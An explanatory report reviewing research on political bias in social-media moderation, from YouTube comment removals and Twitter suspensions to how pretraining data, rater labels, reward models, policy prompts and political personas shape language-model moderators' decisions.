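1. For each comment, estimate the probability that it belongs under a right-leaning video, given its measured features X. This is the propensity score, e(X) = P(right | X). The features included eight categories of words, the video's views, likes and dislikes, whether the video was true, whether the channel was extreme, and whether the comment came before or after the fact-check.
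2. Match each comment with the two comments from the other side whose scores are closest.
3. Average the differences in removal between the matched comments.

For example, a comment with swearing under a false and unpopular video might score 0.8. The method would compare it with left-side comments that also scored about 0.8, rather than with the politer comments more typical of that side. Matching on this one score is enough in principle because the measured features of comments with the same score have the same distribution on both sides, though unmeasured features can still differ.

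| Share of comments that disappeared | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning / right-leaning channel | 2.35% / 4.20% | 2.51% / 2.52% |
| Centrist / extreme channel | 2.14% / 3.65% | 2.36% / 3.57% |
| False / true video | 3.42% / 1.92% | 3.32% / 1.17% |
| Before / after fact-check | 2.73% / 4.20% | 2.87% / 3.54% |

After matching, the gap between left and right shrank to 0.01 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.16. If the controls are right, any remaining difference is at most about 7% of the removal rate, compared with 79% before matching. The other three gaps persisted. Extreme channels on both sides lost more comments, and the researchers saw more of these channels on the right than on the left, which may partly explain why conservatives perceived a bias.

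Some of the controls are debatable. A false video doesn't make the comments under it more hateful, so the video's truth may not belong among the rule-relevant features. If YouTube moderated comments under false videos more strictly, harmless comments under right-leaning videos would be removed more often, and the matching would hide that difference. Controlling for dislikes could likewise hide the effect of partisan flagging.

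Jiang and colleagues tested some of these worries. They recalculated the results on the assumption that fact-checkers had rated right-leaning videos too harshly. Assuming a slight bias changed nothing, but assuming a strong one made YouTube's moderation appear biased against the right too. The result also depended on how they defined left and right. When they excluded channels with scores near zero, gaps reappeared, some against the left and some against the right. The study is good evidence that the raw 79% greatly overstated any bias against the right, but weaker evidence that there was none.

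It is weaker still as evidence about YouTube's own decisions. A missing comment may have been removed by an algorithm, a YouTube reviewer, the channel's owner or the commenter. The researchers simulated self-deletion by assuming that commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments, and the left–right result held. However, they assumed the same rate of self-deletion on both sides, which they admit is a simplification. If 2.5% of comments disappeared on each side, but commenters had deleted half of the missing ones on the left and only a fifth on the right, others would have removed 1.25% of comments on the left and 2% on the right, a large difference that would not show in the totals.

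Bias by channel owners is even harder to see in these data. If a conservative owner deleted liberal comments and a liberal owner deleted conservative ones, the two channels could lose equal shares of their comments. The bias would not show up because the study recorded the channel's politics but not the commenter's.

### Suspended accounts on Twitter

*Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study of Twitter suspensions that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. From 100,000 people who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, the researchers selected 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

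The hashtag used to measure each user's politics is a reasonable guide, although people occasionally use an opponent's slogan to mock it, and people who post campaign hashtags are not typical voters.

The two groups had also behaved differently before the election, when the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the Biden group. The researchers measured quality by having eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). They found the same association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included people in 16 countries.

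A company that suspended people for spreading misinformation, without regard to party, would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters. Neutral rules can produce unequal sanctions in this way, and such a platform would satisfy separation but not independence, as defined earlier. Mosleh and colleagues conclude only that the raw gap isn't evidence of bias. They do not say that Twitter was such a platform, and they accept that some bias may have existed.

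It is tempting to go further and treat a fourfold difference in sharing as a neat explanation for a 4.4-fold difference in suspensions. But penalties need not be proportional to behaviour. Imagine that a platform catches each low-quality link with a probability of 10%, whoever posted it, and suspends an account after a set number of catches. Suppose also that each left-wing account posts 5 such links and each right-wing account posts 20. The chance that an account with n links reaches k catches is

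1 − Σ C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i links from n.

| Catches before suspension | Left-wing accounts suspended | Right-wing accounts suspended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 88% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 61% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 32% | 38 |

In all three rows, the platform ignores politics and the sharing gap is the same, yet the ratio of suspensions ranges from 2 to 38. A ratio of 4.4 could come from a fair system or a biased one, depending on the rule and how the platform enforced it. Detecting bias would require knowing why Twitter suspended each account, or at least comparing Trump and Biden supporters with similar records. The nine months also included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so some suspensions may have had little to do with the quality of the news sources those accounts shared.

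Neutral rules can have unequal effects even on people who follow them. Bao and Liu (2025) built a theoretical model of a platform whose users dislike content from the other side and whose moderators remove only toxic posts. In the model, moderation that ignores ideology can still discourage people from writing non-toxic posts, particularly people in the ideological minority. The model has not been fitted to any platform's removals, but if it is right, a moderator could pass the separation test while the smaller side gradually posted less.

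### The dispute over what counts as misinformation

Critics can reply that the Twitter argument is circular. If the people who decide what "misinformation" or "low quality" means lean left, conservatives will appear to share more of it because of how the terms are defined. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* makes this objection, describing misinformation as a vague and contested category that can be used to disguise bias against particular opinions.

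The researchers anticipated this and also collected ratings from 970 Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By these ratings, the Trump group still shared about four times as many low-quality links. It also shared more of them when only the Republicans' ratings were counted. The balanced panel gave relatively high ratings to the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail*, so it was not simply marking down conservative outlets. Before It's News and Real News Right Now were among the sites it trusted least.

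These panels largely answer the complaint that liberal fact-checkers invented the difference, but they don't resolve other parts of the objection. Before the panel rated anything, someone chose which sites to list, including which to count as hyper-partisan or fake. If that selection missed dubious left-wing sites, no panel could correct for it. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so an accurate story from a disreputable site counts as low quality and a false one from a reputable newspaper doesn't. Some respondents may also have distrusted a site because they had never heard of it.

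More fundamentally, people can agree that a site is untrustworthy and still disagree about whether anyone should lose an account for linking to it. A Republican may distrust Before It's News and still think Twitter was wrong to punish people for sharing it. The panels did not address this disagreement about the rule.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes instead of the list of websites. In this programme on X (formerly Twitter), users propose corrections to individual posts, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes on English-language posts by people whose party the researchers could infer, and 60% of these notes were on Republicans' posts. Of the 19,569 notes that met this standard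 for being shown, 70% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats'. The Republican share was highest for posts about health (82%) and lowest for posts about the economy (64%).

The researchers checked whether Republicans wrote more posts, and found in a random sample of 474,394 that Democrats wrote slightly more. They also considered whether the note-writers were mostly Democrats. In that case, they argue, the requirement for agreement should have made the imbalance smaller among published notes than among proposed ones, but it was larger. This argument is persuasive up to a point, since raters can reject unfair notes. But misleading posts by Democrats could still escape if fewer people were looking for them or if those people wrote worse notes.

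The Community Notes evidence also concerns labels that leave a post up, and two of the three researchers worked on the earlier Twitter study. Even so, it is unlikely that fact-checkers, mixed panels, Republican panels and cross-party note-raters all produced the same asymmetry by mistake. The most reasonable conclusion is that the American right did share more misleading material on these platforms in these years. The pattern may not be permanent, and Rand, one of the researchers, says the argument would apply equally if liberals had shared more of this material and been suspended more often.

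### Volunteers, staff and software

The clearest signs of directional bias come from volunteer moderators on Reddit and Ravelry, while the studies of whole platforms found large raw gaps that differences in user behaviour could explain. This doesn't show that volunteers are biased and paid staff are not, because the researchers recorded different things and volunteers do a different job.

*The Federalists of the Internet?* compares central and local moderation to federal and local government. Central moderators apply one set of policies across a platform, while local moderators write and enforce rules that suit their own members. Volunteer moderators can also choose a community whose politics they like, and some communities exist to promote a political line. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) gives r/SandersForPresident and r/Conservative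 as examples. A moderator who removes an attack on Bernie Sanders from r/SandersForPresident may be enforcing the community's purpose, in which case the bias is in a rule that anyone who joins can see.

The Reddit study's findings are more troubling because they come from local subreddits, which have no obvious reason to favour a party. Someone who wants to discuss a city's roads or schools may have only one busy forum to use. According to Huang, platforms give volunteer moderators practically no guidelines or oversight.

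Platform staff all apply the same rules and cannot choose which communities they moderate, so a bias in the platform's central rules or systems affects every user at once. Volunteer moderators' biases vary between communities and partly offset one another. An AI moderator used across a whole platform is like staff in that its biases affect every user, even if its errors look like those of a partisan volunteer.

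Many removals involve little human judgement. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) used keywords to sort the reasons given for removing Reddit posts. The most common reason, given for 87,123 posts, was that the author had too little karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. Unverified accounts were the reason for 37,972 removals and new accounts for 24,266, while a ban on political content was the reason for only 194. Software can apply rules about karma, verification and account age without reading the post. These rules may still have a political effect, because a user with unpopular views collects downvotes, loses karma and can then fall below the threshold.

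It is risky to treat Reddit's removals as a record of what people decided. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) notes that moderation bots are increasingly common there, and examines whether anonymous accounts lead to more removals by people as opposed to bots. Answering that requires a record of whether a person or a bot made each removal. The YouTube researchers had no such record, and nobody outside Twitter knows how many of the suspensions began with a classifier, a user's report or a staff member.

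Without that record, even equal removal rates can be misleading. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 4% of the left's harmless posts and 6% of the right's, and reviewers confirm half of the flags on the left's posts and a third of those on the right's. Each side loses 2% of its harmless posts, so an outside researcher would find no bias. If the platform then stopped using reviewers and removed everything the classifier flagged, the left would lose 4% of its harmless posts and the right 6%.

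## How training data, labels and feedback shape a model's judgments

A model that wrongly flags more of one side's posts may have learned to do so at any of three stages. In pretraining, it learns language by predicting words in a huge collection of text, some of it political. Developers can then train it on posts that raters have labelled, which turns it into a classifier for hate speech or misinformation. Chatbots go through feedback training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer. A chatbot given a moderation policy therefore reflects pretraining and feedback, while a purpose-built classifier reflects pretraining and labels. To measure one stage's effect, researchers have to change it while keeping the others fixed, which they can do with small open models but rarely with commercial ones.

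### Partisan text in pretraining

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how partisan text affects the decisions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They collected left-wing and right-wing news articles and Reddit posts, filtered out potentially hateful material, and continued RoBERTa's pretraining on each of the four collections separately. They then trained all four resulting versions on the same labelled hate speech and the same fact-checked claims. Because the versions differed only in the partisan text, any difference in their later decisions must come from that text or from chance.

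The extra training text changed the opinions RoBERTa expressed. On a political questionnaire whose social scale runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), training on left-wing Reddit posts moved its score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

Overall performance on hate speech hardly changed. On the dataset that sorts posts by the group they attack, all four versions had a balanced accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful posts a model flags and the share of harmless posts it doesn't flag. The versions differed more when Feng and colleagues scored them separately for each group.

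| Target of the hate speech | News, left / right version | Reddit, left / right version |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 / 88.8 | 89.8 / 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 / 88.9 | 90.0 / 88.4 |
| Muslims | 90.0 / 88.7 | 89.9 / 89.3 |
| Jews | 89.9 / 89.7 | 89.5 / 89.0 |
| Women | 86.8 / 86.4 | 87.4 / 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 / 89.6 | 87.7 / 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 / 86.9 | 86.2 / 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 / 86.4 | 85.1 / 86.9 |

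The left-wing versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black, Asian and Latino people, LGBTQ+ people, Muslims, Jews and women, by up to 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that the right-wing versions were better at detecting attacks on dominant groups such as men and white people, but the evidence for this is less consistent. The right-wing Reddit version was 2.5 points worse than the left-wing one on attacks against men, and the two tied on attacks against Christians.

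These gaps are small. The overall scores carry margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points, and scores for single groups rest on fewer posts, so a one-point gap for one group means little by itself. But the left-wing version scored higher in all 14 comparisons involving the seven minority groups and women, which is hard to attribute to chance. Part of the gap arises because the right-wing versions were slightly worse overall. Feng and colleagues report one score per group rather than separate rates of missed violations and wrongful removals, so we can't tell from the table whether the versions differed in strictness or in how well they distinguished violations from acceptable posts.

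The misinformation results show clearer directional bias. The left-wing versions were stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with those from outlets like CNN and the *New York Times*, and the right-wing versions did the opposite. For example, both right-wing versions accepted a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, and both left-wing versions accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint. Overall performance also varied more on this task, from 88.6% for the version trained on left-wing news to 86.0% for the one trained on right-wing Reddit posts.

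Feng and colleagues suggest combining models with different political leanings. Their combination scored 90.2% on hate speech, compared with 88.8% for the best single model. But combining models usually improves accuracy whatever their politics, and they compared the combination only with single models, so political balance may explain little of the gain.

### What is in current training data

Unlike Feng and colleagues, developers don't choose partisan text on purpose, but the text they collect may still lean one way. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six datasets used to train three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six. There were between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many in the pretraining data, 6.3 times as many in the example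 conversations that OLMo 3's developers used for fine-tuning, and 4.5 times as many in their preference data. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents had any political leaning.

Language models did the sorting, so their own leanings may have affected the count. On news articles that people had already labelled, the models recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than reported. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, found an imbalance in the same direction.

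Ceron and colleagues compared the political positions in the training data with those the models took on 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites. Across eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state, the average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before fine-tuning and rose to 0.96 afterward.

That is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks, partly because each correlation rests on only eight issues. The four pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's positions would probably match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well as its own. The models may have absorbed the politics of their training text, but the result would also fit some other cause that pushes all models in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues accept that they have not shown causation, and they did not test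 moderation.

### Whose labels a classifier learns

Labels are easier to trace, because researchers can ask raters about their politics. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues surveyed 641 Americans about their politics and beliefs and had them all rate the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearing but attacked nobody.

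Conservatives were less likely than liberals to rate the anti-Black posts as racist. The correlation was −0.44, so politics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in these ratings. Specific beliefs were better predictors, with correlations of −0.57 for a scale of racist beliefs (denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities) and 0.53 for the belief that hate speech does harm. But conservatives rated the swearing as more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17). Because they were more lenient about one kind of post and stricter about another, a single difference in threshold can't explain how their ratings differed from liberals'.

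A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, collected labels in a way closer to company practice. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but political leaning no longer did so reliably. The first study's link between politics and ratings may therefore partly reflect those beliefs. Sap and colleagues asked raters for their personal impressions, and raters who must apply a detailed definition may disagree less.

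Most datasets keep only the majority's label for each post, which hides such disagreements. A classifier learns to reproduce those labels, so it inherits the standards of whichever group supplied most of the raters. For example, when Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) recruited raters on Mechanical Turk without a political quota for *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents.

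An invented example shows how this mix of raters could affect labels. Suppose partisans call an insult to their own party offensive 70% of the time and an equally rude insult to the other party offensive 40% of the time, while independents call either insult offensive 55% of the time. If raters are drawn at random from the pool above, the chance that a post is labeled "offensive" is as follows.

| Who decides the label | Insult to Democrats | Insult to Republicans | Gap |
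|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 61% | 49% | 13 points |
| Majority of 3 raters | 67% | 48% | 19 points |
| Majority of 21 raters | 86% | 45% | 41 points |

Democrats and Republicans are equally biased here, so the gap comes entirely from the pool having more raters from one party than the other. Adding raters from that pool widens the gap, because a larger group is more likely to reach the verdict that most of the pool favours. A classifier trained on these labels would learn the same gap, and reproducing it would count as accuracy in a test against labels from the same pool.

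The same problem affects the finding in *BiasX* (2023) that more liberal participants were more accurate than conservative participants at labelling toxic posts. Accuracy here means agreement with reference labels, which also came from people, and the study used only 30 examples. The result may still reflect real skill at spotting implied prejudice.

In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Pofcher, Homan and colleagues tested whether a model picks up the political leanings of the people who label its training data. They took 3,750 YouTube comments on news about LGBTQ+ people and had a Republican, a Democrat and an independent label each one as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on each group's labels. The copies disagreed considerably on new comments, even though they had started out identical and were trained on the same comments.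 Language models without this extra training agreed more with the liberal raters.

Some of that disagreement may not be political. Only one person from each group labelled each comment, so the copies also learned individual quirks. Comparing two copies trained on labels from different Democrats would have shown how much disagreement those quirks alone produce. The task also differs from deciding what to remove, since a comment can be negative about LGBTQ+ people without breaking a platform's rules.

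Classifiers don't always resemble liberal raters. Sap and colleagues compared their raters' judgments with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it doesn't fit the assumption that a mostly liberal workforce always produces a liberal classifier. Political lean can also vary between datasets, because some research teams have deliberately hired liberal raters, while others have used long definitions to keep raters' opinions out.

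### How feedback works

A developer can't ask people to judge every answer a chatbot might give, so it trains a reward model to predict their judgments. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual method. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r, such that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

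If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people would choose A 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, while keeping it fairly close to how it behaved before. In theory, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr),

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give a left-leaning or a right-leaning answer, and the left-leaning one scores half a point higher. With β at 1, the left-leaning answer's share rises from 50% to 62%, and with β at 4 it rises to 88%. A slight lean in the reward model can therefore become a strong one in the chatbot. The old probability also remains in the formula, so feedback adjusts whatever leaning pretraining left behind and doesn't start afresh.

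### A left lean from training on facts

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models for political bias. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three existing open reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

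Human preferences are subjective, so the researchers next trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia model on each of four datasets, which covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher. Larger models usually leaned further left.

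Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content or writing style in the datasets explained the models' left lean. Political content was rare (about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others), and the lean appeared even after they removed what they found. Style could contribute if, for example, false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, because a model might then mark down both. To check, they trained a very simple model that used only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of everyday facts but not on the other three, so style explains only part of the result.

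They left the source of the bias open, and a later study points to the base model, the pretrained model on which developers build the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, Gemma-based models gave high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based ones gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical preference data and settings. The gap shrank early in training and then levelled off. Training on about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it in their experiments, but a pair of models that other researchers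 had trained by a different method still showed it after more than 630,000.

The experiment shows that a reward model can get its values from pretraining even when the feedback data are the same. It doesn't clearly show that either base is further left, since love and freedom are not party positions. The influence of pretraining matters for the truthfulness result because all 12 of those reward models came from the Pythia family, and Ceron and colleagues found 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's pretraining data. The lean that appeared after training on facts may therefore have been there before. However, the Pythia model that Ceron and colleagues questioned had weaker and less consistently left-wing positions than the others. Training several different bases on the same facts would help show whether the lean comes from pretraining.

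Whether a model appears left-leaning also depends on the test. Elle compared the scores of seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys and found that the models agreed most with people from the South with less formal education. Both Elle and Fulay and colleagues tested UltraRM, an open reward model from 2023. Their findings are compatible, since a model can score left-leaning slogans above right-leaning ones and still match the distribution of survey answers in a group that isn't especially left-wing. But this means that "left-leaning" describes a result on one kind of test rather than a general property of the model.

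### Must a harmless model lean left?

Some people think the lean is unavoidable. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes this argument about models that developers have trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, the standard aims of feedback training. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a model to be harmless means teaching it to avoid hate speech, harassment, exclusion and unfairness.
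2. Avoiding harm and ensuring fairness are the moral concerns that liberals stress most. Conservatives also stress loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out.
3. Training a model to be honest means teaching it to follow the best evidence, and the denial of some well-supported findings, such as those on climate change and vaccines, is more common on the far right.
4. A model that is both harmless and honest will therefore lean left, and anyone who wants to remove the lean is asking for a less harmless or less honest model.

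Hagendorff supports the second premise with research linking left-wing governments to lower inequality and better health, and liberals to more reflective thinking. He grants that developers might approximate neutrality, that morality has no agreed ground truth, and that many studies of models' politics rely on poor questionnaires, though he finds the number of such studies convincing.

The second premise supports a narrower conclusion than his. If developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives care about, then current guidelines lean left, but developers could write others. Avoiding harm also isn't a concern of only one party. In the hate speech experiment by Solomon and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which attacks most deserved removal. Conservatives in the study by Sap and colleagues objected more to swearing. In disputes such as abortion, both sides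 say they are preventing harm but disagree about who suffers it. A developer has to decide what counts as harm before training a model to avoid it, and that decision introduces much of the political content.

The honesty premise is stronger for the United States in recent years, given the evidence from fact-checkers and Community Notes that Republicans shared more misleading posts, but it applies only to questions that evidence can settle. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts also favoured left-leaning statements about labour unions and right-leaning ones about taxes and the death penalty. Honesty doesn't obviously require any of these positions, so something besides respect for evidence must be shaping the scores.

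Researchers also disagree about when the lean arises. Hagendorff attributes it mainly to training after pretraining, and Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models moved left at that stage. But OLMo 3 already took mostly left-leaning positions before fine-tuning. If that is typical, harmlessness training may strengthen an existing lean rather than create it. The very lopsided conversations in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data would be consistent with this.

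If every premise were true, the argument could explain unequal removal rates under a misinformation rule. But it wouldn't follow that a harmless model should remove an insult to Democrats and leave up the same insult to Republicans. A developer whose model does that can't defend it as a by-product of harmlessness, because both insults do the same kind of harm.

### When opinions fail to predict decisions

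A model's stated politics may also have little effect on what it flags. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) reports that persona prompts with different political leanings hardly changed one model's decisions about hateful images and text. Civelli and colleagues, however, found that such prompts changed how readily other models flagged content.

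Feedback training also doesn't push all models towards the same labelling errors. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open chat models on tweets that people had already labelled. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless tweets and Qwen 53%. These shifts in the threshold for flagging go in opposite directions and are far larger than the gaps of one or two points in the RoBERTa experiment. The three models differ in pretraining as well as feedback, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

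All three models also missed many tweets opposing abortion. Such tweets made up 67.5% of the sample, but Zephyr found only 27.9% and the other two 43.9%. The models also labelled too many tweets as neutral, which Kotte calls a bias towards neutrality. The models could also have had difficulty with one side's arguments. These two explanations are hard to separate using this sample, because it contained four times as many tweets against abortion as in favour.

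*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) found no uniform political lean in larger commercial and open models. Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT all wrote mostly neutral summaries of political news, though Gemini's were very slightly closer to right-leaning coverage than the others'. When the models classified articles as left, centre or right, the direction of their mistakes changed with the topic. All four tended to place election articles too far right, and all except GPT tended to place articles about race too far left.

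### Inheritance in moderation and in opinions

Researchers have studied pretraining and labels by changing one of them and then measuring the model's judgments on tasks similar to moderation. Feng and colleagues pretrained a model on partisan text, and their misinformation results are the most direct evidence that a model can inherit a bias toward one political side. But they used a small model from 2019 and had to train it on deliberately one-sided text, so the size of the effect may differ in a large model trained on a mixture. Pofcher and colleagues changed the labels instead, using a newer model and a task that resembles moderation.

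The evidence on feedback concerns only opinions. Fulay and colleagues, Elle, and Christian and colleagues all measured how reward models score statements, survey answers or single words, but platforms don't use reward models to decide which posts to remove. Ceron and colleagues also studied opinions, comparing training data with policy positions. To test whether feedback biases moderation, researchers could train two copies of one chatbot, one on the preferences of left-wing raters and the other on those of right-wing raters. They could then give both copies the same written rule and the same pairs of insults, with the insults in each pair differing only in the party attacked.

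## How operators' rules and instructions shift a model's judgments

An operator can change what a model flags without retraining it. The operator can rewrite the policy that accompanies each post, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. It can also tell the model to judge as a particular kind of person, or move the cut-off score above which the platform removes a post. Two platforms could therefore run the same model and still treat the left and the right differently.

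Moving the cut-off can widen the gap in wrongful removals between left and right if the model already scores one side's harmless posts higher, even though the change looks politically neutral because it applies to every post. Suppose a model's scores for harmless posts follow a bell curve on each side, and the right's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher than the left's. With the cut-off two standard deviations above the left's average, the platform wrongly removes 2.3% of the left's harmless posts and 4.5% of the right's. If the operator lowers the cut-off to one standard deviation, those figures rise to 16% and 24%. The gap grows from about 2 percentage points to 8, though the operator may only have wanted to be stricter.

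### Policies written as prompts

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for moderation in which a language model reads the policy itself instead of learning it from labelled posts. The operator can add examples of posts that do and don't break the policy, and can change a rule by editing the prompt.

Wording matters more in a prompt than in guidelines for human raters, because a misleading sentence in a prompt can affect every decision, while thousands of other labels dilute one rater's misreading. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested the effect of wording on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used playlist requests that people had typed into a music platform and that moderators had labelled for hate, self-harm and other violations. They rewrote the same policies in several styles and found that the model was most accurate with policies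 that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with wordy ones.

Two of the rewrites, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different decisions on some of the same requests. The requests weren't political, but the result matters for political bias because two wordings can be equally accurate while their errors affect different groups. For example, one wording might wrongly remove 20 harmless posts by people on the left, while the other wrongly removes 20 by people on the right.

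Some developers now build models specifically to apply an operator's policy. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of prohibited categories and labels posts safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two publicly downloadable models that reason through a supplied policy before classifying text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as accurate only if it was right under every one. On that measure they beat gpt-5-thinking, a general OpenAI model of the time. TechInformed notes that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the newer models may need too much time and computing power to check every post.

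A model may receive instructions besides the operator's policy. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the companies that use the model. A platform could write an even-handed policy and still get lopsided decisions because of an instruction higher in the stack, which it may not be able to read. Running a downloaded model avoids a vendor's hidden prompt, but not the effects of the vendor's training. Neumann and colleagues conclude that prompts alone can't guarantee how a model will moderate.

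### Judging posts as a political persona

Personas can shift a model's judgments even when the written definition of a violation stays the same. Civelli and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. They took 200,000 short, invented descriptions of people, such as a graduate student who organises protests.
2. They had each of six models answer the 62 items of the Political Compass Test as each of these people. The answers placed every persona on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).
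3. For each model, they chose 400 extreme personas, 100 from each quadrant. They favoured personas that were far from the centre and close to the quadrant's diagonal.
4. They had the model judge the same material as each of the 400. Three models judged 10,000 texts, and three that can process images judged 458 memes.

A persona's political position depended on the model's answers, and its description did not have to mention politics. One persona classed as libertarian-left was a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. In such cases the model may have given its usual political answers.

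Averaged over all the personas, accuracy barely changed for the three text models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.808 without a persona and 0.813 with one, and the other two changed by about a percentage point or less. Accuracy fell from 0.638 to 0.573 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which judged memes. The share of items that the models flagged as hateful varied more between quadrants.

| Share of items flagged | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right | Libertarian left |
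|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (texts) | 28.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (texts) | 31.5% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (texts) | 29.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| Idefics3-8B (memes) | 10.1% | 11.2% | 11.8% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (memes) | 3.2% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (memes) | 48.6% | 48.1% | 45.1% | 53.2% |

Five of the six models had their highest flag rates under libertarian-left personas. The difference between left and right explains only part of the pattern. For Llama-3.1-70B, moving from authoritarian to libertarian personas raised the flag rate at least as much as moving from right to left. Qwen2.5-32B flagged slightly less under authoritarian-left personas than under authoritarian-right ones.

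Accuracy hides these differences, as the reported precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the model flags) show. For Llama-3.1-70B, these figures imply that about 218 of every 1,000 texts were hateful. Under authoritarian-right personas, the model caught about 161 of these and wrongly flagged 154 harmless texts. Under libertarian-left personas, it caught 182 and wrongly flagged 185. The 21 additional correct flags offset most of the 31 additional wrong ones, so accuracy fell by only one point, although people posting harmless texts would have noticed the change.

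Civelli and colleagues then tested the models on political abuse, using 688 Reddit posts that attacked groups such as liberals or Republicans. For each model, they chose a separate set of personas, 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far economic right. The dataset labels every post as hateful, so a higher flag rate means fewer missed violations.

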